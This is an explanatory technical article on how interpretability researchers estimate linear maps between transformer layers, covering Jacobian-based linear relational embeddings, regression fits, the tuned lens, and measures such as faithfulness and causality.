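# Estimating linear maps between concept representations across neural network layers

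## What is being estimated when a concept is carried from one layer to another?

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activation vector, to the next. Interpretability researchers, who study what a network represents internally, often look for a concept as a direction among these vectors. For example, activations for cities in France may lie further along one direction than activations for other cities. But each layer changes the vector, so a direction found at one layer may not represent the same concept at another. Estimating a linear map between layers means finding one matrix, usually with a constant vector added, that turns activations at one layer into a good approximation of activations at a later one. The same matrix then maps concept directions from the first layer to the later one. Most work on the problem concerns transformers, the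 type of network behind current language models.

### The residual stream and its directions

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes it as a memory shared by all the layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, write the update as h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f(h(ℓ)), where ℓ numbers the layers. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models they study, has 32 layers and 4,096 entries in each vector. The formula doesn't show that f also depends on other token positions, because the attention step in each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens. At the bottom of the network,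 the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. At the top, a fixed "unembedding" matrix converts the vector into the next-token prediction, which is a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The linear representation hypothesis says that concepts are directions in this space. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, state it as z = Ac, where z is the activation, c lists how strongly each concept is present in a text, and A is a fixed matrix. If one concept grows by λ, the activation moves by λ times that concept's column of A, whatever else the text is about. That column is the concept vector. Joshi and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an assumption, though one supported by a long line of evidence. They expect far more concepts than dimensions, so the concept vectors cannot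 all be at right angles to each other.

The logit lens, an early technique that applies the unembedding matrix directly to intermediate activations, works only if directions persist from layer to layer. This is plausible because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, but according to the Anthropic paper the lens's readouts in the earlier layers are uninterpretable. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured how concept vectors move in 12-layer models of about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Through the first phase of the network, a single rotation carried the whole set of concept vectors from layer to layer with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Oskin had fitted that rotation to ordinary token activations, not to the concepts, so the result is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the concepts chosen. Over the layers near the output, where the model settles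 on its answer, the best rotation captures only 0.38 of the change, and the vector grows 1.74 times longer, which no rotation can bring about. These are one author's measurements on small models, but they suggest that neither fixed directions nor a shared rotation can describe the whole depth of a network, which is why researchers are interested in estimating a general matrix.

### One formula, two problems

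Let h be the activation at an earlier layer, the source layer. The task is to find a matrix W and a vector b such that Wh + b is close to the activation at a later layer, the target layer. This function is an affine map, with slope W and bias term b. If each vector has 4,096 entries, W contains almost 17 million numbers. Researchers estimate W and b either from the network's derivatives or by fitting recorded pairs of activations. Both methods give an approximation, because the true computation is nonlinear and depends on the surrounding text, so a given W and b can be accurate only over some range of inputs.

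The formula covers two quite different problems. In one, both vectors belong to the same token, at layers 10 and 20 for instance, and the text can be anything. The source vector is then one of the terms that add up to the target vector, so even the crudest guess (W the identity matrix, b zero) has some justification.

The other problem is to map a subject's representation to an object's. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) use the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which the model should continue with "trumpet". The source is the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and the target is the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the instrument. The map therefore crosses token positions as well as layers, and attention has to move the information between positions. Each relation has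 its own matrix W and bias b, so "plays the instrument" and "is located in the country of" have different maps. Using the source vector unchanged predicted poorly, as did only adding a constant to it, and the map needed both the matrix and the bias.

### Where the idea comes from

Hernandez and colleagues call their subject-to-object map a linear relational embedding (LRE), a name they took from Paccanaro and Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (2000; journal version 2001). Paccanaro and Hinton started from facts written as triplets of a concept, a relation, and a second concept. They gave each concept a vector and each relation a matrix, then adjusted them all together so that multiplying the first concept's vector by the relation's matrix gave a vector closer to the second concept's vector than to any other concept's.

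Their simplest illustration is arithmetic on a ten-hour clock. The concepts are the numbers 0 to 9, and the relations are the nine operations from −4 to +4, which makes 90 triplets such as (4, +3, 7). One can solve this by hand in two dimensions by placing the numbers on a circle at intervals of 36 degrees and representing "+3" as the matrix that rotates by 108 degrees. The number 4 is at 144 degrees, so the rotation moves it to 252 degrees, the position of 7.

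Paccanaro and Hinton trained their system on 70 of the 90 triplets, and it then answered all 90 correctly. The learned solution places the numbers on a circle, where "+1" is a turn of about 108 degrees backwards and "+3" is a turn of about 36 degrees forwards, so neighbouring numbers are not next to each other. With 50 numbers and 350 of 450 triplets for training, the solution they show answered 446 correctly.

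Paccanaro and Hinton trained the system to maximise the probability of the right answer relative to all the other concepts. They could not simply minimise the squared distance between prediction and answer, because the system can reach zero error by shrinking every vector and matrix to zero. In a trained language model the activations are already fixed, so plain squared error is usable again. *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space* attributes most of the mistakes on family trees to confusing "brother of" with "son of the parents of". The second relation makes every man his own brother, and the matrix had not captured the extra condition that rules this out.

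Paccanaro and Hinton built their vectors so that matrices could represent the relations between them. Hernandez and colleagues studied a language model that was not explicitly trained to make its relations linear, so they had to test whether they were.

### Changes go forward, readouts go back

One distinction is not visible in the clock example's rotations but matters for almost any other matrix. Ignoring b, suppose W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5).

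Adding the vector (1, 0) to the source activation changes the target activation by W times (1, 0), which is (3, 4). W maps a change in the source activation to the resulting change in the target, so it also maps a concept vector, understood as the shift that occurs when a concept is added. The bias term cancels because it is present both before and after the change.

A readout direction is a different kind of object. It is a vector whose dot product with an activation measures how strongly a concept or token is present. The transpose of W (its rows turned into columns) carries readout directions backward, from the target layer to the source layer. For example, the readout direction (0, 1) at the target layer picks out the second coordinate. Multiplying it by the transpose of W gives (4, 5), the direction at the source layer that measures the same thing in advance. The dot product of (4, 5)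 with the source change (1, 0) is 4, which equals the dot product of (0, 1) with the target change (3, 4).

The same pair of numbers, (0, 1), can also be read as a change at the target. Applying the inverse of W gives the change at the source that would have produced it, which is (0, 0.2). The vectors (4, 5) and (0, 0.2) point about 39 degrees apart. So the counterpart at layer 10 of "the France direction at layer 20" depends on whether the direction is used to measure the concept or to add it. The two answers always share a direction only when W is a rotation, possibly with a uniform stretch or a reflection. If Oskin's result holds more widely, confusing them would do modest harm in early layers and more near the output.

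The Jacobian lens, which the Anthropic paper introduces, is an example of the backward route. Each row of the unembedding matrix is the readout direction of one token at the final layer. Multiplying that matrix by an averaged matrix of derivatives from an earlier layer gives one readout direction per token at that layer.

### Singular values, rank and participation ratio

The gap between transpose and inverse becomes clearer once the matrix is in pieces. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into separate channels. Each channel has an input direction, an output direction and a gain, the singular value. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has two channels:

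| Input direction | Singular value | Output direction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | √45 ≈ 6.71 | (1, 3)/√10 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | (3, −1)/√10 |

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition to show that the transpose turns a readout direction into a mixture of the input directions. Each input direction's share is its singular value times the overlap between the readout and the matching output direction. For the readout (0, 1), the mixture is 4.5 × (1, 1) − 0.5 × (1, −1), which is (4, 5) again, and the strong channel dominates it. The inverse divides by the singular values instead of multiplying by them, so its mixture is 0.1 × (1, 1) − 0.1 × (1, −1), or (0, 0.2), and the two channels count equally. A channel a thousand times weaker would make up almost all of the inverse's mixture, so people who invert such maps usually discard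 the weakest channels first.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, in this case 2. Rank ignores their size, so a singular value of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 6.71. The participation ratio takes size into account. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) gives the formula for a matrix, in which the sum of the squared singular values is squared and then divided by the sum of their fourth powers. For the example this is (45 + 5)² / (45² + 5²) = 2500/2050, or about 1.22, so the matrix in effect has little more than one channel. The ratio lies between 1 and the rank, and *Differential Functionalism* (2026) points out that it equals the rank only when all the non-zero singular values are the same. Oskin applies the same formula to the spread of the activations themselves, which measures how many directions the data occupy, not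 how many of those directions a map passes on.

In real models the unevenness can be extreme. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied together the derivative matrices of all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found an effective rank of about 7, out of 4,096 directions. For the last layer alone it was about 436. They calculated effective rank from entropy, and the participation ratio of the same matrix is never higher. A map across the whole depth of such a network transmits a few directions strongly and the rest weakly, so how much can be recovered by going backward depends heavily on the distance between the source and target layers.

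### Three tests of a map

A map with a small squared error can still mispredict the parts of the activation that the model uses. Researchers studying relations therefore rely on three other measures.

Hernandez and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of new subjects for which the map and the model predict the same token. They apply the map to the subject's activation, decode the result with the model's output head, and compare the top token with the model's actual top token. In GPT-J, the score exceeded 60% for almost half of the 47 relations they tried. For the relation between a company and its CEO, none of the linear methods they compared scored above 6%, even though GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. They conclude that the model uses some nonlinear procedure there. This is plausible, but the regression in that comparison had only eight training examples, so the result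 doesn't prove that no affine map exists. The measure also checks only the first token of the answer, so it cannot distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill of Rights", as Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) note in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*.

A faithful map might track what the model does without describing anything the model relies on. Causality tests this by intervention. Researchers invert the map to compute an edit to the subject's activation, such as one that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", and then run the rest of the model from the edited activation. Hernandez and colleagues count a success only if the intended object becomes the model's top prediction. Chanin and colleagues require only that the new object become more probable than the old one, and they edit every layer, whereas Hernandez and colleagues edit one. Causality scores from the two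 papers therefore should not be compared directly.

Chanin and colleagues replace faithfulness with classification accuracy, which measures the quality of the recovered concept vectors, not of the map itself. They define a concept as a relation together with an object, such as "located in country: France", and give each concept one vector in the space of subject activations. To classify the activation for "Paris", they take its dot product with each country's vector and choose the country with the largest result. On Llama2-7b, their vectors reached an accuracy of 0.81 and a causality of 0.78. Vectors made by averaging activations reached 0.70 and 0.55, so a vector can classify tolerably and still be poor at changing the model's output.

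The two tests can call for different vectors, because classification uses the vector as a readout direction while editing adds it to an activation. Chanin and colleagues use the same vector for both, computed through the inverse, a method suited to editing. It still classified better than a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier trained directly to separate the labels, which scored 0.73. On this dataset, at least, using one vector for both tests does not seem to have hurt classification much.

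## How is the map for one relation computed from Jacobians?

Hernandez and colleagues compute the map for a relation from the network's derivatives at eight subjects instead of training it. They assume that the network applies nearly the same affine map to all subjects of that relation. If so, the derivative at one musician is close to the slope W for every musician.

### From a tangent to a map

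In the example "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the source activation and F(s) the target activation. The function F is the network's computation from s to F(s), with the rest of the prompt held fixed. The Jacobian J of F is its matrix of partial derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in F(s) changes as the j-th number in s changes.

A first-order Taylor expansion around one subject s₀ gives

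F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀)

which is an affine map with slope J and bias F(s₀) − Js₀. In one dimension it would be the tangent line at s₀, and like any tangent it can be badly wrong far from the point where it touches the curve. Hernandez and colleagues therefore compute the slope and the bias at n subjects and average each of them:

W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, rearrange this into a form that is easier to picture. The prediction for a new subject s is the mean of F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ) over the n training subjects, where each term extends the tangent at sᵢ to s. Hernandez and colleagues also multiply W by a constant β (2.25 for GPT-J), because the mean Jacobian underestimates how fast the target changes.

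We can write the true computation as F(s) = Ws + b + ε(s), where ε is the nonlinear error. Hernandez and colleagues show that the averaged estimates of W and b are unbiased if ε and its derivative ε′ both average to zero over the relation's subjects. Each Jacobian equals W + ε′, so if the ε′ terms cancel, the mean Jacobian is W.

Estimating the bias b correctly requires slightly more than ε and ε′ averaging to zero. Suppose F(s) = s² in one dimension, with training subjects at 1 and 3. The line 4s − 3 passes through both points, so ε is zero at each. The slopes of F there are 2 and 6, which differ from 4 by −2 and +2, so ε′ also averages to zero and the mean slope is correct. But the tangents are 2s − 1 and 6s − 9, and their mean intercept is −5 instead of −3. This happens because the derivation subtracts Ws from F(s), whereas the estimator subtracts Jᵢsᵢ, with each subject's own Jacobian.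 The two agree on average only if the product of ε′ and s also averages to zero, so the error in b depends on how the Jacobian varies from subject to subject. Even an unbiased estimate can be inaccurate, because errors that cancel over a whole relation can still be large for every subject.

### The procedure

For one relation, Hernandez and colleagues draw eight subject–object pairs at random. They compute a Jacobian for each pair, using the other seven as few-shot examples earlier in the prompt. For example, a prompt might list seven musicians with their instruments and end in "Miles Davis plays the". Without the examples, the model might continue with "blues", and the Jacobian would describe how the subject affects a prediction other than the instrument.

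They take s from the last token of the subject's name, because earlier studies of factual recall had found much of a model's information about an entity at that position in the middle layers. For each relation, they try many source layers and keep the one where edits computed from the map work best. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they never chose a layer later than layer 11. They always use the last layer as the target, but the method doesn't require this. Linear-Relational, a PyTorch library, treats an LRE as a map between any subject layer and any object layer.

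Hernandez and colleagues tested their maps only on facts that the model gets right. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that the eight training examples work as well when the model gets them wrong. Every model can therefore use the same eight, which makes models easier to compare. The result also suggests that the Jacobian captures how the network passes along information about the subject, and that this process differs little between right and wrong answers.

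### What a Jacobian costs

Reverse-mode automatic differentiation, the method used in ordinary network training, takes a vector u at the output and returns the product uᵀJ after one backward pass, rather than the full matrix J. If u has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, the result is row k of J. PyTorch's tutorial *Jacobians, Hessians, hvp, vhp, and more* builds the whole matrix this way, one unit vector after another. PyTorch's built-in function, documented in *torch.autograd.functional.jacobian*, also makes one gradient call per row by default.

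GPT-J's activations have 4,096 entries, so one Jacobian takes 4,096 backward passes and eight take 32,768. Batching the rows saves time but doesn't reduce their number. In the PyTorch tutorial, batching cut the time for a 16-by-16 Jacobian from 1.39 to 0.38 milliseconds. Forward-mode differentiation, which builds the matrix column by column, is preferable when there are many more outputs than inputs, but it has no such advantage here because the matrix is square.

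Measuring faithfulness requires only the matrix's product with each test subject's activation s, not the matrix itself. Rohweder and colleagues compute that product by differentiating twice. One backward pass with a placeholder vector u gives Jᵀu, which is linear in u, and differentiating the dot product of Jᵀu and s with respect to u gives Js. This takes a small constant number of passes instead of thousands, but they had to switch off the fast "fused" attention routines, which don't support second derivatives. Each product applies to only one subject, so computing the full matrix becomes worthwhile when there are thousands of subjects or when someone wants to invert it.

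Hernandez and colleagues chose n = 8 because it was the largest number they could fit on one 48-gigabyte graphics card with GPT-J. For most relations, the scores begin to level off after n = 5. So few Jacobians can be enough to estimate a matrix with almost 17 million entries only because each one supplies a value for every entry.

### Results on GPT-J

Hernandez and colleagues assembled 47 relations with about 11,000 subject–object pairs. Twenty-six of the relations are factual ("company CEO"), eight are common sense ("fruit outside color"), six are linguistic ("verb past tense") and seven concern stereotypes ("occupation gender"). GPT-J answered about half of the pairs correctly, and only those count towards its scores. Each relation's score is an average over 24 trials, each with a different random set of training examples.

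Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. Grammatical relations scored highest, with 98% for comparatives and 95% for past tenses. "Person father" (7%) and "person mother" (14%) were among the lowest, along with "company CEO". The wording of the prompt hardly mattered, as four ways of asking for a country's capital gave between 84% and 87%.

In all four categories of relation, the LRE was more faithful than decoding s directly or adding a constant to it. It was also more faithful than a linear regression trained on eight subject–object pairs, and than an LRE computed from the subject's embedding, which is its vector before the first layer. The low scores of the embedding version show that the map depends on what the early layers add to the subject's activation and isn't merely matching words.

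Estimating the map by regression was much harder than estimating it with the LRE. Eight pairs of activations contain no information about directions in which the eight subjects don't differ, whereas a Jacobian gives the effect of a small change in any direction.

Even before the model encounters the relation, the subject's activation s apparently contains the information that the map uses. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by taking s from a prompt that contained only the subject's name, without the few-shot examples. Maps computed with the examples did about as well on these activations as on those from prompts that included the examples.

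GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B gave similar results. The ranking of relations in GPT-J correlated at 0.85 with the GPT-2-XL ranking and at 0.71 with the LLaMA-13B ranking, but the latter two rankings correlated at only 0.58 with each other.

Hernandez and colleagues point out that the linear map works worst for relations whose answers are names of people or companies, and suggest that there may be too many possible answers to encode linearly at one layer. The number of answers can't be the whole explanation, because "Pokemon evolution" has 44 different answers and a faithfulness of 15%, while "adjective antonym" has 95 and a faithfulness of 69%.

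### The drop in late layers

The map's faithfulness depends heavily on the source layer. For "plays the sport of" in GPT-J, the map works from about layer 7 to layer 17, and then faithfulness drops sharply. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that this reflects a "mode switch", in which the activation at "Lionel Messi" encodes facts about Messi in the middle layers, but information for predicting the word after the name displaces those facts in later layers.

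To test this, they removed the words that express the relation, so that the prompt reads "LeBron James basketball", "Roger Federer tennis", "Lionel Messi". The next word after the name is now the answer. With this prompt, faithfulness kept rising in the late layers instead of falling.

This fits their explanation, but it also fits a more mundane one. In the ordinary prompt, attention has to carry information from the subject's position to the position where the model makes its prediction. Once the relevant attention steps are over, changing s no longer changes the output. After the last attention step the Jacobian is exactly zero, whatever s contains, so faithfulness has to fall at some point. In the shortened prompt the two positions are the same, so the residual stream carries s straight to the output. Decoding the late activations with a map computed at a middle layer might help distinguish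 the two explanations, if the two layers encode facts in a similar enough way.

### The attribute lens

Because the map needs only an activation, one can apply it to activations from prompts that don't ask about the relation. Hernandez and colleagues call this the attribute lens. They apply a relation's map to an activation anywhere in a text and decode the result into tokens to see what the network encodes about that attribute. For the text "Bill Bradley was a", which names a US senator, one lens gives high scores to basketball, the sport he played, and another to Princeton, the university he attended. The logit lens, applied to the same activations, shows candidates for the next word.

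The lens was tested on prompts designed to make GPT-J output false statements. One kind of prompt contains a false sentence twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then begins it a third time. The other contains the sentence once and adds the instruction "Repeat exactly". There were 11,891 prompts of each kind, all about facts that the model completes correctly without the distracting text. The lens is applied at the last mention of the subject, here "England".

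| Prompt | Correct answer ranked first | Correct answer in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition, model's output | 2% | 41% |
| Repetition, attribute lens | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction, model's output | 3% | 25% |
| Instruction, attribute lens | 63% | 78% |

So the activation at "England" usually still encodes London when the model is about to output Oslo. However, the quality of the map limits the lens's success rate. For "company CEO", the lens would reveal very little, so an empty result would not show that the model lacks the knowledge.

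### Replications on other data and newer models

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, repeated the method with the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. On GPT-J, the affine map had a faithfulness of 95% over 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, and 61% over the other relations. Llama-7b gave similar results. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, Llama-7b's score was 68%, so the high scores for word forms may not extend beyond English.

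In October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues recomputed the maps for 28 of the original relations on OLMo-3-7B, a model from 2025. The table compares the maps' faithfulness on OLMo-3-7B and GPT-J for some of these relations.

| Relation | Distinct answers | GPT-J | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Country's capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gender of a first name | 2 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
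| Person's sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Person's native language | 30 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Country's currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Landmark's country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Person's mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Person's father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Company's CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The highest and lowest scores have hardly changed, but several relations in the middle look much more linear in the newer model. Some of that improvement may come from the protocol, because Rohweder and colleagues chose both the layer and β for each relation to maximise faithfulness, using the same subjects they scored. Hernandez and colleagues used one β for the whole model and chose layers to suit their edits.

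For OLMo-3-7B, the score of 0.88 for capitals also rests on fewer than ten test countries. In a separate experiment, Rohweder and colleagues tested the map for capitals on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which the model named both cities correctly. The map reproduced the model's answer for only 12. It succeeded on seven of the nine countries from the original dataset but only five of the 13 they had added, which are rarer in text. For Kazakhstan it returned the country's own name, and for Morocco it returned Paris.

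High faithfulness scores can also be misleading. Two relations about US presidents, with years as answers, at first scored 1.000. The tokenizer of OLMo-3-7B splits off the space before a number as a separate token, so the map and the model had both predicted a space every time. After a correction, the scores were 0.74 and 0.79. For "person university", the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns that faithfulness can be inflated when the map and the model keep producing one default token. Merullo and colleagues prefer to judge maps by causality for this reason.

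### Why some relations are more linear than others

Merullo and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. They computed LREs for 25 factual relations at several stages of training and counted how often each subject and object had appeared together by then. The counts correlated with causality at 0.82. In OLMo-7B, a relation reliably had a good map once its subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, whether this happened early or late in training. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker correlation (0.46) in OLMo-3-7B, though they used faithfulness instead of causality and counted whole documents.

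Their own proposal is that a relation is linear when its answer is among the things the model readily associates with the subject. They computed Jacobians under the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with a country or a person in the gap, and measured how highly the resulting readout ranks the model's answer to each relation's question. This readout uses no information about the relation, yet its score correlates with the faithfulness of the relation's LRE at 0.74 in OLMo-3-7B and at 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. The plain logit lens predicts faithfulness even better in GPT-J and Qwen3 8B. This is evidence against the need for a Jacobian readout but not against the proposal, since the logit lens doesn't use the relation either.

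The map for one relation may capture a broader property than that relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the map for each of 47 relations to the subjects of all the others. Some maps scored above 0.7 on a relation they were not made for. For instance, the maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait overlap. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties such as "gender" or "country of". They obtained these maps by training, but maps from Jacobians are probably no more specific. They also ran the Jacobian method on the 47 relations, with eight examples each, and it predicted the correct answer 41% of the time on average.

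Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, call the Jacobian approximations "crude" and instead train maps to match the model's output probabilities. They find that linearity varies with the phrasing of the relation, which Hernandez and colleagues had not seen in the few relations they checked. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, fitted maps to much more data per relation and report linear encoding in a case where earlier work with a few Jacobians had found none. On T-REx, a benchmark of facts from Wikipedia, their maps ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time in three Llama and Qwen models, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Some relations that look nonlinear when the map is estimated from eight Jacobians may therefore have a usable affine map.

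## How is a map fitted to recorded activations?

One can fit a map by running the network on many texts, recording the source activation h and the target activation y for each, and finding the W and b that best predict y from h. This works between any two layers and takes no backward passes, because it doesn't differentiate the network. But it needs far more examples than the Jacobian method, and the resulting W and b depend on how one measures the error.

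### Least squares

The least-squares map minimises the average of ‖Wh + b − y‖² over the recorded pairs. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = ȳ − Wh̄

where h̄ and ȳ are the average source and target activations. The map therefore always sends the average source activation to the average target activation. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero then gives

W = KC⁻¹

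C is the covariance matrix of the source, the average of (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ. K is the cross-covariance between target and source, the average of (y − ȳ)(h − h̄)ᵀ. In one dimension, W is the covariance of h and y divided by the variance of h, which is the slope of an ordinary regression line.

Multiplying by the inverse of C separates the contributions of source coordinates that vary together. Suppose h has two coordinates, each with variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the target is a copy of the first. Then K is (1, 0.9), so the second coordinate looks almost as informative as the first. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives (1, 0), which is the correct map.

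### Eight examples in 4,096 dimensions

C has an inverse only if there are more examples than dimensions. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 entries, so a unique least-squares map requires at least 4,097 examples.

With eight examples, the source activations span at most seven directions once their average is subtracted, because the eight differences sum to zero. Infinitely many maps then reproduce all eight targets exactly. Numerical software usually returns the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares. This map has rank at most 7 and sends the other 4,089 directions to zero. A random direction has on average 0.17% of its squared length within those seven, so the map would lose nearly all of a concept vector unless the eight examples happened to differ in that concept.

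Eight target activations supply 32,768 numbers for estimating W, which has about 16.8 million entries. Each of the eight Jacobians that Hernandez and colleagues average gives a value for every entry, so their regression on eight examples was at a large disadvantage.

Having slightly more examples than dimensions isn't enough either. If the inputs are normally distributed and the noise is independent, a map fitted without a bias term has an expected error on new data that is higher than the best linear map's by a fraction d/(n − d − 1), where n is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and 8,192 examples, the error is about twice the best map's. The fitted map looks much better than it is on the examples used to fit it. Even a map of this size fitted to pure noise would explain about half the variance in those examples. Scores for fitted maps therefore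 mean little unless they come from held-out data or n is much larger than d.

### Restricting the matrix

When data are scarce, one can restrict W. The table gives three restricted fits beside the unrestricted one.

| Fit | Formula for W | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | KC⁻¹ | The examples cover every source direction well |
| Ridge regression | K(C + λI)⁻¹ | Directions in which the source barely varies can be neglected |
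| Orthogonal (Procrustes) | UVᵀ, where K = USVᵀ | The layers differ only by a rotation or reflection |
| Reduced-rank regression | PKC⁻¹ | A few target directions contain nearly everything predictable |

Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of W's squared entries to the error. Along a principal direction of the source with variance v, this penalty multiplies the least-squares slope by v/(v + λ). With λ = 1, the slope keeps 99% of its size where the variance is 100, but only 1% where the variance is 0.01. The penalty stabilises the fit but does not supply missing information. With eight examples, K has rank at most 7, and so does the ridge solution.

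The ridge penalty pulls W towards zero, which is a strange default for two layers of the same residual stream. Fitting a matrix to the difference y − h and then adding the identity matrix to it pulls W towards the identity instead. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) applies ridge regression to this difference, but for a single transformer block at a time.

The orthogonal fit needs only the singular value decomposition of K, not an inverse of C. The resulting map preserves lengths and angles, so it cannot represent one concept growing while another shrinks. This restriction can be an advantage. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses the orthogonal fit to remove the rotation between two layers, so that what remains can be attributed to nonlinear reasoning steps. That inference assumes that the logical facts are linearly decodable and the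 reasoning is nonlinear.

Reduced-rank regression finds the best map whose rank is at most k. It computes the least-squares map, then projects that map's predictions onto their k main directions of variation (the matrix P in the table). This differs from keeping the k largest singular values of W, because a large singular value contributes nothing if the source never varies along its input direction. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) uses reduced-rank regression to count the directions a map needs to reach 90% of its full accuracy. It avoids the singular values of W because a few coordinates of very large scale dominate them.

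Training the map by gradient descent, instead of computing the exact solution, can be slow when the source activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In one early block of GPT-2, the most variable source direction had about 30 million times the variance of the least variable. After 3,000 training steps, a linear layer explained 25% of the variance in the block's output, while the exact solution explained 95%. Whipp estimates that training would have needed about 50,000 steps to match the exact solution. A trained linear map can therefore score poorly because its training is unfinished rather than because the network is nonlinear.

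### Regression between any two layers

*Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) fitted least-squares maps between every pair of layers in GPT-2 and in BERT, an older model that fills in masked words. It used activations from 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, recorded at one random position per sentence, with no bias term or ridge penalty. The larger GPT-2 has 1,600 dimensions, so by the textbook formula, having only 9,000 examples would raise the error by about 22%. That is tolerable, but 9,000 examples would be too few for a current model with 4,096 dimensions.

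Each fitted map was compared with the identity, which leaves the source activation unchanged. The fitted maps predicted later activations better than the identity did throughout both networks. In BERT, the identity failed completely between most layers.

They then decoded the predicted last-layer activation and checked how often its top token matched the model's own, which is the same idea as faithfulness. In GPT-2's early layers, the fitted map's top token matched 28% to 45% of the time. Up to layer 44 of 48, the fitted map usually beat the identity by more than 20%. For BERT, they also judged by hand whether the top five tokens were plausible in the sentence. The fitted maps produced plausible tokens 85.4% of the time, compared with 52.8% for the identity.

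The maps also worked on other kinds of text. When Yom Din and colleagues swapped maps fitted to Wikipedia with maps fitted to news sentences, GPT-2's agreement scores fell by 5.5% in one direction and 8% in the other, relative to their original values, while BERT's hardly changed. Both datasets are edited English sentences, so these results provide little evidence about code or conversation.

To find out which parts of a block resist linear approximation, researchers replaced the attention, feed-forward or normalisation steps with fitted maps and left the rest of the network running. Replacing attention did the least harm, which is surprising because attention is the only step that brings in information from other tokens, and a map applied to one token at a time cannot do that. They suggest that the later layers seldom need new context.

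### The tuned lens

Squared error penalises errors of the same size equally in every direction, even though some directions hardly affect the model's output. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) therefore train their maps to match the model's output. For each layer, they learn a matrix A and a vector b that transform the activation h into Ah + b, which they decode with the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the decoded next-token distribution is from the model's actual one.

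This fit has no closed-form solution, so training starts from the identity map and runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens in total. Training a full set of maps takes under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. Yom Din and colleagues, who worked at the same time, point out that their regression needs much less computing.

The main alternative to the tuned lens was the logit lens, which had failed to give plausible predictions for several models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The logit lens also systematically favours some tokens over others, with a bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The tuned lens was much less biased and predicted the next token better in every model family tested, up to 20 billion parameters.

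Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on the same directions as the model. In Pythia 410M, they found the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output at layer 18, then removed them from the model's activations. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but only a small effect on the model.

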